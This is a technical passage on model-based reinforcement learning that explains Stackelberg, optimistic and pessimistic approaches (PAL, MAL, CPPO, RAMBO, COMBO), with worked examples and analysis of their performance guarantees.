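Neither algorithm uses the full Stackelberg gradient. Rajeswaran and colleagues drop the implicit term, citing the success of similar shortcuts in other areas of machine learning. This avoids considerable computation. Their model networks have two hidden layers of 512 units, so the connections between those layers alone have 262,144 parameters. The matrix of second derivatives for these parameters would have about 69 billion entries if written out in full.

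PAL omits the implicit term in the leader's gradient, which in an ideal case would exactly cancel the part of the update that exploits the model's errors. Suppose the follower always finds a model that predicts the current policy's value exactly. The value of π in its own best-fitting model then equals its real value J(π) for every policy, so the leader's full gradient is ∇J. If the model is held fixed, however, the gradient is ∇J + ∇e, where e is the amount by which the model overstates a policy's value. The implicit term is the full gradient minus this one, or −∇e. Without it, PAL's updates partly follow ∇e, and PAL has to limit the effect with small policy steps and frequent refitting.

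### Results on simulated robots

The main experiments used four simulated tasks. A three-fingered claw turned a faucet to a given angle, a four-legged robot turned to face a given direction, an arm with seven joints reached for points in space, and a hand with 24 degrees of freedom rotated a pen. The goals changed from episode to episode. All four schedules used the same type of policy update, neural-network models and random variation in the policy's actions. Rajeswaran and colleagues ran each schedule with five random seeds.

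PAL and MAL learned every task with nearly steady improvement, and PAL learned faster. Simultaneous gradient steps eventually came close to a 100 per cent success rate, but they took much longer and their performance fluctuated. Mutual best response made no consistent progress. Because the four schedules share so many components, this comparison is fairly good evidence that the relative speed of the two players matters, but it can't show whether the Stackelberg gradient matters, since none of the schedules used it.

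The paper also reports results on three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of simulated environments: balancing a pendulum, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The strongest baseline was MBPO, a 2019 method that trains an actor-critic on short model rollouts. Rajeswaran and colleagues claim that their approach used about half as much real data as MBPO on the pendulum and Hopper, and about a tenth as much as the other methods. They took the baselines' learning curves from the MBPO paper instead of rerunning the methods. On Hopper and Ant, they added the speed of the robot's centre of mass to the observations because they needed it to calculate rewards in simulated rollouts. They note that earlier work had made similar changes, but the efficiency ratios are still less reliable than the comparison among the four schedules.

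Rajeswaran and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer to measuring exploitation. On the faucet task, they ran the same policy separately in the model and in the simulator and compared the faucet's angle over time. The error shrank during training, and over long rollouts it was around 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. They could also train on rollouts of several hundred steps, whereas many other methods stop after about ten. The reward depends on the faucet's angle, so a model that tracks the angle well leaves the policy little to exploit. But this is one task with one easily summarised outcome, and the angle error only indirectly measures how far the model overstates value.

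In two further tests, the reaching task changed partway through training. When the robot's forearm changed length after 10,000 samples, PAL recovered faster. When the goals moved to a different region after 8,000 samples, MAL recovered faster. Rajeswaran and colleagues explain that PAL soon discards data from the old arm, while MAL's model has learned from a wider range of movements and can be reused for new goals. They recommend PAL where the dynamics may drift and MAL where the task may change. This explanation is plausible, but PAL also had a much smaller data buffer in these tests, so the amount of old data may matter more than which player leads. Performance also dropped after both changes before further training restored it, so the tests measure how quickly an agent adapts with new data and provide little evidence about whether a finished policy can withstand a change.

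These results are from 2020 and compare PAL and MAL with methods published in 2018 and 2019, so they don't establish how either would compare with current methods. The framework has stayed in use longer than the particular algorithms. Murphy still uses the term "model-as-leader" and states that the approach converges to the best policy if the model converges to the truth, or to a model that gives the same values. This requires a sufficiently powerful model and a policy that explores widely enough, which is also needed to escape the equilibrium where the robot stands still. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the leader-follower structure to a different pair of learners, one that learns how to represent states and one that learns Q-values.

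Rajeswaran and colleagues left the implicit term for future work. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in ROMBRL, an offline method with an adversarial model. The paper relies on a convergence theorem from Fiez and colleagues (2020), which applies to smooth games when training starts close enough to an equilibrium and uses unbiased gradient estimates with suitably decreasing step sizes. The theorem covers updates that include the implicit term, so it does not guarantee convergence for PAL or MAL as Rajeswaran and colleagues ran them.

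### Ensembles as a worst-case follower

The discussion so far has assumed that the follower has a single best response. In PAL it usually has many, because models that agree on everything the policy has done can disagree about what it has not done. Rajeswaran and colleagues adopt the cautious convention for such ties, under which the leader prepares for the response that is worst for it. With the policy as leader, the problem becomes

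maximize over π the smallest Ĵ(π, m) among the models m that fit π's data best.

A learner can't search every model that is a best response to the policy, but it can train several networks from different random starting points. Earlier work had treated such ensembles as a useful heuristic, while Rajeswaran and colleagues interpret them as a finite approximation to the set of best responses. Under this interpretation, a robust method that improves the policy against the network under which it performs worst is solving an approximate Stackelberg game.

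Their own algorithm effectively averages over the ensemble instead of taking the worst case. It trains four networks, simulates rollouts in each and improves the policy on all the rollouts together. Suppose three networks each predict a return of 50 for a familiar gait, but predict 80, 75 and 20 for an untried lurch. The policy learns to lurch because the average return is about 58, whereas a policy trained against the worst case of 20 would keep the familiar gait. The experiments therefore don't test the worst-case interpretation. Even an algorithm that used the minimum would be protected only if at least one of its few networks predicted that the lurch would end in a fall.

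The same convention has the opposite effect in MAL, where the model leads. Several policies may be equally good in the model, and the worst of these for the model is the one that visits the states where its predictions are least accurate. Rajeswaran and colleagues use this to justify bonuses that send the agent towards states where the networks disagree. Such bonuses help an online learner find and correct the model's errors, but in offline learning they would steer the policy into the regions that MOPO and MOReL penalise.

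### When model and policy share one objective

Model and policy can also cooperate. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, object that most algorithms train the model for accuracy and the policy for return, although a more accurate model does not always produce a better policy. They train both to maximize a single quantity. It is the discounted sum, over rollouts in the model, of the modified reward

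r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ),

where r is the original reward, which must be positive, p is the probability of the simulated transition in the real environment, and q is its probability in the model. The ratio p/q is small when the model makes an outcome more likely than it really is, so its logarithm acts as a penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the expected sum never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's real expected return, whatever the policy and the model.

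The model that maximizes this quantity is optimistic. Ideally, it multiplies the true probability of each whole trajectory by that trajectory's return and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose chance alone decides whether a run returns 30 or 10, with equal probability. The ideal model gives the better outcome a probability of ¾. The average return in the model is then 25, although the real average is 20. The penalty corrects for this:

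¾[ln 30 + ln(0.5/0.75)] + ¼[ln 10 + ln(0.5/0.25)] = ln 20.

So an optimistic model need not lead to an overestimate, but only if the policy pays for the optimism through the penalty.

The real probability p is unknown, so the algorithm trains a classifier to tell real transitions from simulated ones and estimates log(p/q) from its output. The guarantee therefore depends on the classifier being optimal. The method behaved as intended in small grid worlds. In one, the real noise pushed the agent in all directions equally, but the noise in the learned model pushed it towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one that used Q-learning with the correct model. In another, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to make the same prediction for every cell in a 3 × 3 block, which blurred the obstacles. The classifier detected the resulting errors, and the policy avoided those areas. Without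 the classifier-based penalty, the policy tried to walk through a wall.

On continuous robot tasks, however, the penalty hurt performance, apparently because it discouraged exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's objective and kept the optimistic model, although their analysis shows that this combination can overestimate returns. The learned model made some tasks visibly easier than they really were. In one, a puck slid towards the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it, and in another, HalfCheetah became more likely to stay upright after tripping. The simplified method performed about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. Its value estimates were also more accurate than MBPO's on a drawer-opening task. The experiments were online, so the agent kept collecting real transitions that could correct the model.

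Offline training lacks that safeguard. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained only to raise returns in its own rollouts can drift away from the true dynamics and mislead the policy. As evidence, they cite results from two earlier papers, in which a method that adapted its model to raise returns did worse than one that kept its model fixed. This comparison is weak support because methods from different papers differ in many ways, but the mechanism is straightforward. Suppose two models fit the recorded data equally well, but a lurch is worth 80 in the first and 20 in the second. Training the model to raise the policy's value favours the first, the policy learns to lurch, and no fall is ever recorded. A classifier may not help, since it has no real lurches to compare with the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues therefore train the model to lower the policy's value as far as the data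 allow.

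## Planning against the worst model the data allow

How much an adversarial model can lower a policy's value depends on which models count as consistent with the data. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, define a set of such models and look for the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. They prove what a solution to this problem would guarantee but leave open how to find one with neural networks.

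### The uncertainty set

The learner starts from a class M of candidate models, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent. It fits the maximum-likelihood model m̂ to the n recorded transitions. The uncertainty set, M_D, contains every model m in M that satisfies

average of TV(m̂, m)² over the n recorded state-action pairs ≤ ξ,

where TV(m̂, m) is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions for that pair. The number ξ acts as a budget for disagreement with m̂. Writing Ĵ(π, m) for the value of policy π in model m, as before, the worst-case value of a policy is

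J_w(π) = the smallest Ĵ(π, m) among the models m in M_D.

The maximin problem is to find the policy π̂ with the highest J_w. Uehara and Sun call this procedure CPPO-TV, where CPPO stands for constrained pessimistic policy optimization. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner knows the reward function, although they say that the extension to unknown rewards is straightforward.

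The average covers only recorded pairs, so, as Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) point out in *RAMBO-RL*, the constraint does not restrict the model's predictions elsewhere. If no recorded transition shows the robot lurching forward, a model in which every lurch ends in a fall satisfies the constraint as well as m̂ does. The constraint also barely restricts predictions for rarely recorded pairs. A squared total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the adversary can change its predictions arbitrarily for any group of pairs that makes up at most a fraction ξ of the data. With ξ = 0.0004 and a million transitions, that is up to 400 transitions.

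The model class can still constrain predictions outside the data. Suppose the only unknown in the robot's physics is the strength of its motors. A model with the wrong strength then mispredicts ordinary steps as well as lurches, so data on ordinary steps rule it out. A flexible neural network can change its predictions for lurches while barely changing those for ordinary steps. The network therefore affects how pessimistic the worst model is about an untried action, as does ξ.

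### A lower bound for every policy at once

Suppose the real environment, m\*, belongs to the uncertainty set. The smallest value over a set can't exceed the value at any one of its members, so for every policy π

J_w(π) ≤ Ĵ(π, m\*) = J(π).

This proves that the worst-case value is a lower bound on the real one. The bound holds for all policies at once, however many the learner searches, because whether m\* is in the set doesn't depend on which policy the learner later picks. In the earlier example of 100 gaits that were all worth 50, the gait with the highest estimate appeared to be worth 75. If the learner ranks the gaits by J_w instead, and the real environment is in the set, the highest score is at most 50.

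For any comparison policy π, it follows that

J(π̂) ≥ J_w(π̂) ≥ J_w(π) = J(π) − [J(π) − J_w(π)].

The first step uses the lower bound, and the second holds because π̂ maximizes J_w. The learned policy can therefore fall short of π by at most the bracketed term, which is the amount by which the worst model underestimates π's value. Pessimism about a policy thus hurts the learner only if that policy would have been a good choice.

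MOPO's guarantee has the same structure, but it requires a bound on the model's error at every state and action, whereas Uehara and Sun need only a bound on the average error over the recorded data, which maximum-likelihood training controls. They note that earlier pessimistic model-based methods often assume a pointwise measure of uncertainty, which limits them to special kinds of model. In this respect the maximin problem is better justified than a reward penalty, but it requires the learner to find the worst model in a large set.

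### Coverage and the performance guarantee

How much the worst model understates a policy's value depends on how well the data cover what that policy does. Uehara and Sun measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = the largest value, over models m in M, of (average TV(m, m\*)² where π goes) / (average TV(m, m\*)² on the data).

The upper average is over the states and actions that π visits in the real environment, with later steps discounted, and the lower one is over the distribution that produced the data. A coefficient of 1 means no model in the class can be worse on π's states and actions than on the recorded ones. The coefficient never exceeds the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. For example, if the policy spends 5 per cent of its time in postures that make up 0.1 per cent of the data, the largest ratio is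 at least 50.

The main theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c/(1 − γ)² × √( C(π) ln(c′|M|/δ) / n ),

where |M| is the number of models in the class and c and c′ are constants. The proof has three steps.

1. A standard result for maximum-likelihood estimation says that the average squared error of m̂ is at most of order ln(|M|/δ)/n. Setting ξ to a suitable multiple of this quantity puts the real environment in the set with high probability.
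2. Any other model m in the set is also close to m̂, so it is close to the real environment. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², its average squared distance from m\* on the recorded data is at most 4ξ. A concentration inequality extends this, up to a constant, to the distribution the data came from.
3. The coverage coefficient converts this average into one over the states and actions that π visits. A version of the simulation lemma then converts it into a difference in value.

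The result requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to match, whereas many earlier guarantees require the data to cover every policy. If the data cover only a decent walking gait, π̂ should do about as well as that gait. If they also cover the best gait, π̂ should be nearly optimal. The learner does not need the value of C(π), which it could not calculate because C(π) depends on the real environment.

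For structured model classes, the coefficient can be finite even when a policy visits pairs that the data never contain. In the example with unknown motor strength, a model that is wrong about lurches is also wrong about steps, so data about steps can also cover lurches. Uehara and Sun work out several such cases. When the next-state probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, the data only have to cover the directions in feature space that the policy uses. When the state consists of separate parts that each depend on a few others, the data have to cover the configurations of each part but not every combination of them.

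Uehara and Sun also emphasize that the guarantee applies to comparison policies that use the whole history of states and actions, which they consider useful when the data don't cover the optimal policy. But a guarantee for memoryless policies would be enough. For every history-dependent policy, there is a memoryless one, possibly randomized, that visits the same states and actions equally often in the real environment, so it has the same value and coverage coefficient. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of candidate policies, which is more useful. When they convert a model-free method by Xie and colleagues (2021) to the same setting, its bound grows with the logarithm of that number.

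When used to certify a particular robot, the bound is as loose as the simulation lemma it relies on. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 requires a typical total variation error of at most 0.001 even with perfect coverage, or about 0.00014 if the coverage coefficient is 50.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the real environment. This assumption fails on the D4RL robots because their physics is deterministic and the usual models predict normal distributions, which is also why total variation was useless for MOPO's penalty. The failure also affects the lower bound, because the real environment could enter the set only if ξ were at least 1, which would admit every model in the class.

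The second assumption is that ξ has the right size. If it is too small, the real environment may lie outside the set and J_w may overstate the real value, while a ξ that is too large makes the worst model needlessly bad. The theorem gives ξ as a constant times ln(c′|M|/δ)/n but leaves the constants unspecified. A crude count suggests that the formula would be of little use for neural networks even if they were known. A network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to 2 to the power of 3.2 million models, a number whose natural logarithm is about 2.2 million. With a million transitions and a constant of 1, ξ would be about 2.2, so every model would qualify. Finer measures of a network's complexity may give smaller values, but in practice someone has to choose ξ by judgement or tuning, as with MOPO's penalty weight.

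The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the maximin problem. If the policy falls short of the best worst-case value by 2, the bound on its performance gets worse by 2. Failing to find the worst model is more serious. If the search for a harmful model stops at one that isn't the worst, the policy's score can be higher than J_w. The size of this error varies between policies, so training will favour policies for which the search fails badly. The same selection effect causes model exploitation, so a weak adversary can leave the policy with errors to exploit even if the uncertainty set is perfectly chosen.

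### A worked example

Suppose a robot chooses once whether to step, hop or leap. It earns a reward of 1 if it stays upright and 0 if it falls. The data contain 9,900 steps, 100 hops and no leaps. The maximum-likelihood model puts the probability of staying upright at 0.60 for a step and 0.75 for a hop, and the network happens to predict 0.95 for a leap. A learner that maximizes expected reward under this model will choose to leap.

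For a yes-or-no outcome, the total variation distance between two predictions is just the difference between their probabilities. If the adversary lowers the probability for a step by x and for a hop by y, the constraint with ξ = 0.0004 is

0.99x² + 0.01y² ≤ 0.0004.

Leaps don't appear in it because their share of the data is zero. With 10,000 records, this ξ is about nine times the squared error expected from chance alone, so the real environment is almost certain to be in the set. To find the worst case for a single action, the adversary assigns all the allowed error to that action.

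| Action | Share of data | Estimated value | Largest reduction | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 99% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Hop | 1% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Leap | 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Among single actions, the robot should step. The estimate for a hop is much higher, but 100 trials leave too much room for error.

A policy that steps 90 per cent of the time and hops 10 per cent of the time does slightly better. Its estimated value is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.615. The adversary now wants to make 0.9x + 0.1y as large as the constraint permits. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the maximum is

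√( 0.0004 × (0.9²/0.99 + 0.1²/0.01) ) ≈ 0.027,

so the worst-case value is about 0.588. The adversary reaches it by lowering the probability for a step by 0.013 and for a hop by 0.148. Both reductions are smaller than those in the table, because each uses up budget that the other could have used. The best possible mix hops about 12 per cent of the time and has nearly the same worst-case value. In its worst model, a step and a hop are equally good, so no change in the mix would help against that model. Adding leaps only does harm, since the adversary can make them worthless for free.

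In this example, the coverage coefficient is about 1 for always stepping, 100 for always hopping and infinite for leaping. It is 10 for the 90/10 mix, because the mix hops ten times as often as hops appear in the data.

### Rectangular and non-rectangular sets

In the example, mixing helps because the adversary has one budget for all actions. If it instead had a separate limit for each action, 0.02 for a step and 0.20 for a hop, the 90/10 mix would have a worst-case value of 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.577, less than the 0.58 for always stepping. Theorists call an uncertainty set rectangular if the adversary can choose its prediction for each state-action pair independently of the others. The set with separate limits is rectangular, but Uehara and Sun's set generally isn't, because a single average ties all the predictions together.

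With separate limits, planning against the worst case in this example is exactly the same as applying a reward penalty. The learner subtracts 0.02 from the value of a step, 0.20 from that of a hop and 0.95 from that of a leap, whatever else the policy does. For the recorded actions the penalty is √(ξ/share), which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. The adversary behind the MOPO-style penalty also had a separate limit for each state and action. Under a shared budget, no fixed list of penalties gives the worst-case value of every policy, because the reduction for a hop depends on how often the policy chooses a step.

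The difference can be large when there are many state-action pairs. If 100 pairs occur equally often in the data, each has a share of 0.01, and the adversary can move any one of them by 10√ξ if it leaves the rest alone, but only by √ξ each if it moves all 100 equally. A rectangular set that allows the full 10√ξ everywhere still gives a valid lower bound, since it contains every model in the original set, but the bound can be far more pessimistic.

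Rectangular sets are much easier to plan with, however. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that one can then solve the maximin problem by dynamic programming. The worst-case value of the best policy satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × the smallest expected V(s′) the set allows at (s, a) ].

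An algorithm can start from a guess for V and apply this equation repeatedly, solving one small minimisation for each state and action, until the values settle.

The recursion no longer works when postures share a budget, because the minimisations can't be done separately. How badly the model can predict the outcome in one posture depends on how much of the budget it has used on others, and the best place to use it depends on where the policy goes. Memory can also become useful to the policy, because early outcomes may reveal which model the adversary chose. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) showed that for general non-rectangular sets, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. This rules out an efficient general method unless P = NP, but it doesn't by itself settle how hard the problem is for a set with one averaged budget.

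Uehara and Sun are more optimistic. They write that their problem fits into the framework of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui, whose algorithms are practical for small tabular problems, and that extending these algorithms with function approximation could give approximate solutions to larger ones. But the algorithms rely on rectangularity, which Uehara and Sun's set of models lacks. One could apply them to a larger rectangular set and still get a lower bound, but it would be more pessimistic. Uehara and Sun leave a formal justification to future work.

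They also propose an algorithm that avoids the search for a worst model. It starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it on the data. It then repeatedly draws a model from the updated distribution and improves the policy by one small step in that model. They prove a guarantee for this method too, but it holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior, so a policy could still do badly in the robot's actual environment. The method also has to sample from the updated distribution, which is difficult when the models are neural networks.

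Rigter and colleagues also say that it is unclear how to find the worst model in the set. Their algorithm, RAMBO, approximates that model by gradient descent.

### The likelihood-ratio version and the disputed lemmas

Uehara and Sun analyse a second uncertainty set, which they describe as generally easier to compute. It contains every model whose average log-likelihood on the recorded transitions is within ζ of the maximum, and they call this version CPPO-LR, for likelihood ratio. In the robot example, ζ = 0.00085 gives almost the same worst cases as before, about 0.58 for a step and 0.55 for a hop, and again leaves leaps unrestricted. This version is appealing for neural networks because model training already computes the log-likelihood.

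Chen and colleagues state in a footnote to the 2026 version of their paper that the analysis of CPPO-LR is incorrect, and cite Lemmas 6 and 7 in Uehara and Sun's appendix. The footnote doesn't identify the error. Lemma 7 is the claim that the real environment is in the set, and Lemma 6 is the claim that every model in the set is close to the real environment. Uehara and Sun use both to prove their guarantee for CPPO-LR with infinite model classes. Their results for CPPO-LR on tables of states and on models linear in known features appear to depend on the same lemmas, although the proof refers to them by other numbers.

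The proof of the main theorem about CPPO-TV uses the standard result for maximum-likelihood estimation and a concentration inequality, but neither lemma, so the guarantee for the maximin problem with the total variation constraint holds even if both lemmas are wrong.

For a finite class, the two facts that CPPO-LR needs also have a proof that doesn't use these lemmas. Take any model m, divide the probability of each recorded transition under m by its probability under m\*, and multiply these ratios. Since the data come from m\*, the expected value of this product is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds |M|/δ with probability at most δ/|M|. Summing this bound over all models shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model's total log-likelihood exceeds the real environment's by more than ln(|M|/δ). The real environment is then in the set if ζ is at least ln(|M|/δ)/n.

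For the second fact, take the square root of each ratio before multiplying. The expected square root is at most 1 − t/2, where t is the average squared total variation distance between m and m\* under the distribution that produced the data. Over n transitions, the expected product is therefore at most e^(−nt/2). The same use of Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

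t ≤ ζ + 2 ln(|M|/δ)/n.

The rest of the proof is the same as for CPPO-TV, so the guarantee for CPPO-LR with a finite class holds regardless of any errors in the lemmas.

For infinite classes, Uehara and Sun group the models and represent each group by a function that lies just above all its members. Each function can add up to as much as 1 + 1/n, so it is not quite a probability distribution. Lemma 7 claims a failure probability of at most δ, but its printed proof arrives at eδ, about 2.7 times as much. This slip is harmless because it only changes a constant inside the logarithm. The square-root argument also seems to extend to these functions with larger constants, so the result looks repairable, although Chen and colleagues may have a more serious error in mind.

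Even if repaired, the theorem would not directly cover the normally distributed predictions of the usual neural-network models. The fineness of the grouping depends on the volume of the state space, which must be finite, whereas a normal distribution gives some probability to states arbitrarily far away. Chen and colleagues define their own set with an average KL divergence from the maximum-likelihood model and prove separate guarantees for it, using the same coverage coefficient.

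## RAMBO: training the model to lower the policy's value

RAMBO (Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline RL) searches for the worst model during training. Rigter and colleagues train the model both to predict the recorded transitions and to lower the current policy's value. They alternate these updates with updates to the policy that raise its value in the model. The alternation comes from an earlier method in which the adversary was a second agent.

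### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) jointly trained a protagonist that controls a simulated robot and an adversary that pushes it. For the walking robot, the adversary applies forces to both feet. At each step the protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum. Training alternates between updating the protagonist several times with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the protagonist fixed. The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise adapt to one particular pattern of pushes.

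The method treats an error in a simulator as an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is similar to a force on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. A robot that can withstand any push of a certain size should therefore cope with errors equivalent to pushes of that size.

Pinto and colleagues tested this by changing the robot's mass and the floor's friction after training. Policies trained against the adversary generally kept more of their reward than policies trained without one. In the unchanged simulator, the best policy trained against an adversary earned 5,854 on Walker2d and 5,444 on HalfCheetah, while the best policy trained without one earned 5,418 and 5,093. The two earned about the same on Hopper and a swimming robot.

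These results concern robustness to changes after training. The agents trained in the MuJoCo simulator rather than in a learned model, so the experiments don't show whether an adversary stops a policy from exploiting a learned model's errors.

The designer also has to limit the adversary's strength by hand. Pinto and colleagues note that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the adversary converges faster than the protagonist and produces overly aggressive disturbances. In RAMBO, the recorded data limit the adversary instead, because training penalizes the model for mispredicting them.

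### The model gradient

To train the model as an adversary, one needs to know how the policy's value changes with the model's parameters. Let m_φ(s′, r | s, a) be the probability that a model with parameters φ gives to next state s′ and reward r, and let V_φ(s) be the policy's value in that model. Then

V_φ(s) = E[ r + γV_φ(s′) ],

where the policy picks a and the model generates s′ and r. Changing φ affects this value in two ways. It changes the probabilities of the outcomes at this step, and it changes the value of the next state, because the same model generates all later steps. Differentiation gives one term for each effect:

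∇V_φ(s) = E[ (r + γV_φ(s′)) ∇log m_φ(s′, r | s, a) ] + γE[ ∇V_φ(s′) ].

The logarithm comes from the identity ∇m = m∇log m, which turns a sum over all possible outcomes into an average over simulated ones. Applying the formula again to ∇V_φ(s′), and then to every later state, gives the gradient of the policy's overall value in the model:

∇Ĵ(π, φ) = E[ g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … ],

where g_t = (r_t + γV_φ(s_{t+1})) ∇log m_φ(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t).

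Rigter and colleagues call this the model gradient. It applies the policy gradient, a standard formula for improving a policy, to the model. The input is therefore a state and an action instead of just a state, and the output is a next state and a reward instead of an action. RAMBO doesn't need a separate adversary because the model itself is the adversary.

Subtracting Q(s, a) from r + γV_φ(s′) doesn't change the average gradient, because the model's probabilities always add up to 1. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better an outcome is than the average outcome of the same action. Suppose the model predicts that a lurch leaves the robot upright with probability 0.9, in a posture worth 80, and otherwise makes it fall, which is worth 0. Ignoring the immediate reward and discounting, the lurch is worth 72, so staying upright has an advantage of 8 and falling has one of −72.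 Gradient descent on the value therefore makes staying upright less likely and falling more likely.

RAMBO's networks predict normal distributions, so the search is more local than this example suggests. For a one-dimensional state with a known reward, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean equals γ times the average slope of the value function around the prediction. Each update moves the prediction slightly towards nearby states with lower values. Suppose the model predicts a tilt of 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the robot would fall at 20 degrees. The simulated outcomes will almost never include a fall, so the adversary can reach a fall only if the critic's values already decline as the tilt increases from 5 to 20 degrees.

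Rigter gives another reason why the normal distribution is a limitation. It suits deterministic simulators, but many real problems have several distinct outcomes. If a lurch can end either upright or on the floor, a single normal distribution fitted to both outcomes will be centred somewhere between them.

### From the constraint to the loss

Used alone, the model gradient would make every prediction as bad as possible. In Uehara and Sun's problem, the average squared total variation distance from the maximum-likelihood model must stay below ξ. A standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier, η:

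maximize over η ≥ 0 the smallest value, over φ, of Ĵ(π, φ) + η( average TV² − ξ ).

The multiplier rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when there is room to spare. Rigter and colleagues simplify this in several steps and arrive at the loss

λĴ(π, φ) − average log m_φ(s′, r | s, a) over the recorded transitions.

Here λ is the adversarial weight. Minimizing the second term alone would give the maximum-likelihood model. The table lists the differences between the original problem and the algorithm.

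| Maximin problem | RAMBO |
|---|---|
| Multiplier that enforces the limit ξ | Fixed adversarial weight λ, and no ξ |
| Total variation distance from the maximum-likelihood model | Log-likelihood of the recorded transitions |
| Model with the lowest value in the set | Model after a limited number of gradient steps |
| Exact value of the policy in the model | Estimate from a critic that also trains on recorded transitions |
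| One worst model | Five adversarial networks, with a random choice between them for each rollout |

Replacing total variation with log-likelihood weakens the theory only slightly, because Uehara and Sun's second uncertainty set already uses the log-likelihood. Adding that set's constraint to the objective with a fixed multiplier gives RAMBO's loss, apart from scaling and constants.

Fixing the weight has a larger effect. For the robot with 9,900 recorded steps and 100 recorded hops, the worst model under a shared budget of ξ = 0.0004 lowered the value of always stepping by 0.02 and that of always hopping by 0.20. With a fixed weight and the squared total variation distance, the adversary chooses the reduction x for a step to minimize −λx + 0.99x², which gives x = λ/1.98. For a hop the reduction is λ/0.02, until the hop is worthless. A weight of 0.004 lowers the value of hopping by the same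 0.20 but that of stepping by only 0.002, which is less than the ordinary sampling error. Raising the weight to 0.04 lowers the value of stepping by 0.02, as the shared budget did, but makes hopping worthless.

No single weight reproduces both worst cases, because the correct multiplier depends on the policy. With a fixed weight, the reduction for a single action is inversely proportional to its share of the data rather than to the square root of that share, so rare actions are penalized far more relative to common ones.

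RAMBO also rescales the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This makes it easier to use one weight for different robots, but it changes the trade-off again, because the adversarial update is about as strong when outcomes differ by 1 point of value as when they differ by 50.

### The training loop

RAMBO starts by fitting seven networks to the data by maximum likelihood and keeps the five that predict 1,000 held-out transitions best. On the MuJoCo robots, it also trains the initial policy to imitate the recorded actions. It then repeats three steps 2,000 times:

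1. Start rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states, and add them to a store of recent simulated data.
2. Make 1,000 updates to the actor and critic, each on 256 transitions, half of them recorded and half simulated.
3. Make 1,000 updates to the model. Each uses 256 recorded transitions for the likelihood and 256 simulated ones for the model gradient.

The model gradient in step 3 uses the values from the critic in step 2, so the adversary needs no separate value network. A run takes 24 to 30 hours on half of a data-centre GPU.

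Neither the policy nor the model is a leader in the Stackelberg sense. Each takes the same number of steps while the other stays fixed, and neither update includes the implicit term for the other player's response. Chen and colleagues criticise this alternation and replace it with a leader-follower structure in ROMBRL.

### Why the lower bound no longer holds

Only the policy's value in the worst model, J_w(π), is guaranteed to be a lower bound on its real value, J(π). In a model that is bad but not the worst, the policy's value may be above or below J(π). Suppose a lurch is worth 80 in the maximum-likelihood model, 20 in reality and 0 in the worst model. Partway through training, the adversary may have lowered it only to 40, which is twice its real value, so the policy can still exploit the error.

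Rigter and colleagues state the lower bound and the performance guarantee for the maximin problem, and they describe their algorithm as an approximate solution. They don't prove that its model comes close to the worst one, and their remarks on tuning suggest that the search often stops well short of it. They report that if λ is too small, adversarial training has no effect because the model changes too slowly. With exact minimisation and a flexible enough network, any positive λ would eventually make a lurch that isn't in the dataset worthless.

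For unrecorded actions, then, λ mainly sets how fast the model becomes pessimistic, and the length of training determines how pessimistic it ends up. The theory assumes the worst model, but RAMBO stops searching before it finds that model. MOPO has a similar gap between theory and practice because its error estimate is unproven.

Rigter and colleagues found that training can become unstable and the critic's values extremely negative if λ is too large. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* later tested this instability directly.

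### COMBO and the gradual arrival of pessimism

An unfinished search can also have an advantage, which Rigter and colleagues demonstrate by comparing RAMBO with COMBO. In this method, by several of MOPO's authors, the model stays fixed and the critic becomes pessimistic. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, train the critic to minimize

β( average Q on simulated pairs − average Q on recorded pairs ) + ½ average( Q − target )²,

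where the target is the usual reward plus discounted next value. The β term pushes down the values of state-action pairs from model rollouts and pushes up the values of recorded ones. Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting value is a lower bound on the policy's real value, apart from sampling error, without any estimate of the model's uncertainty.

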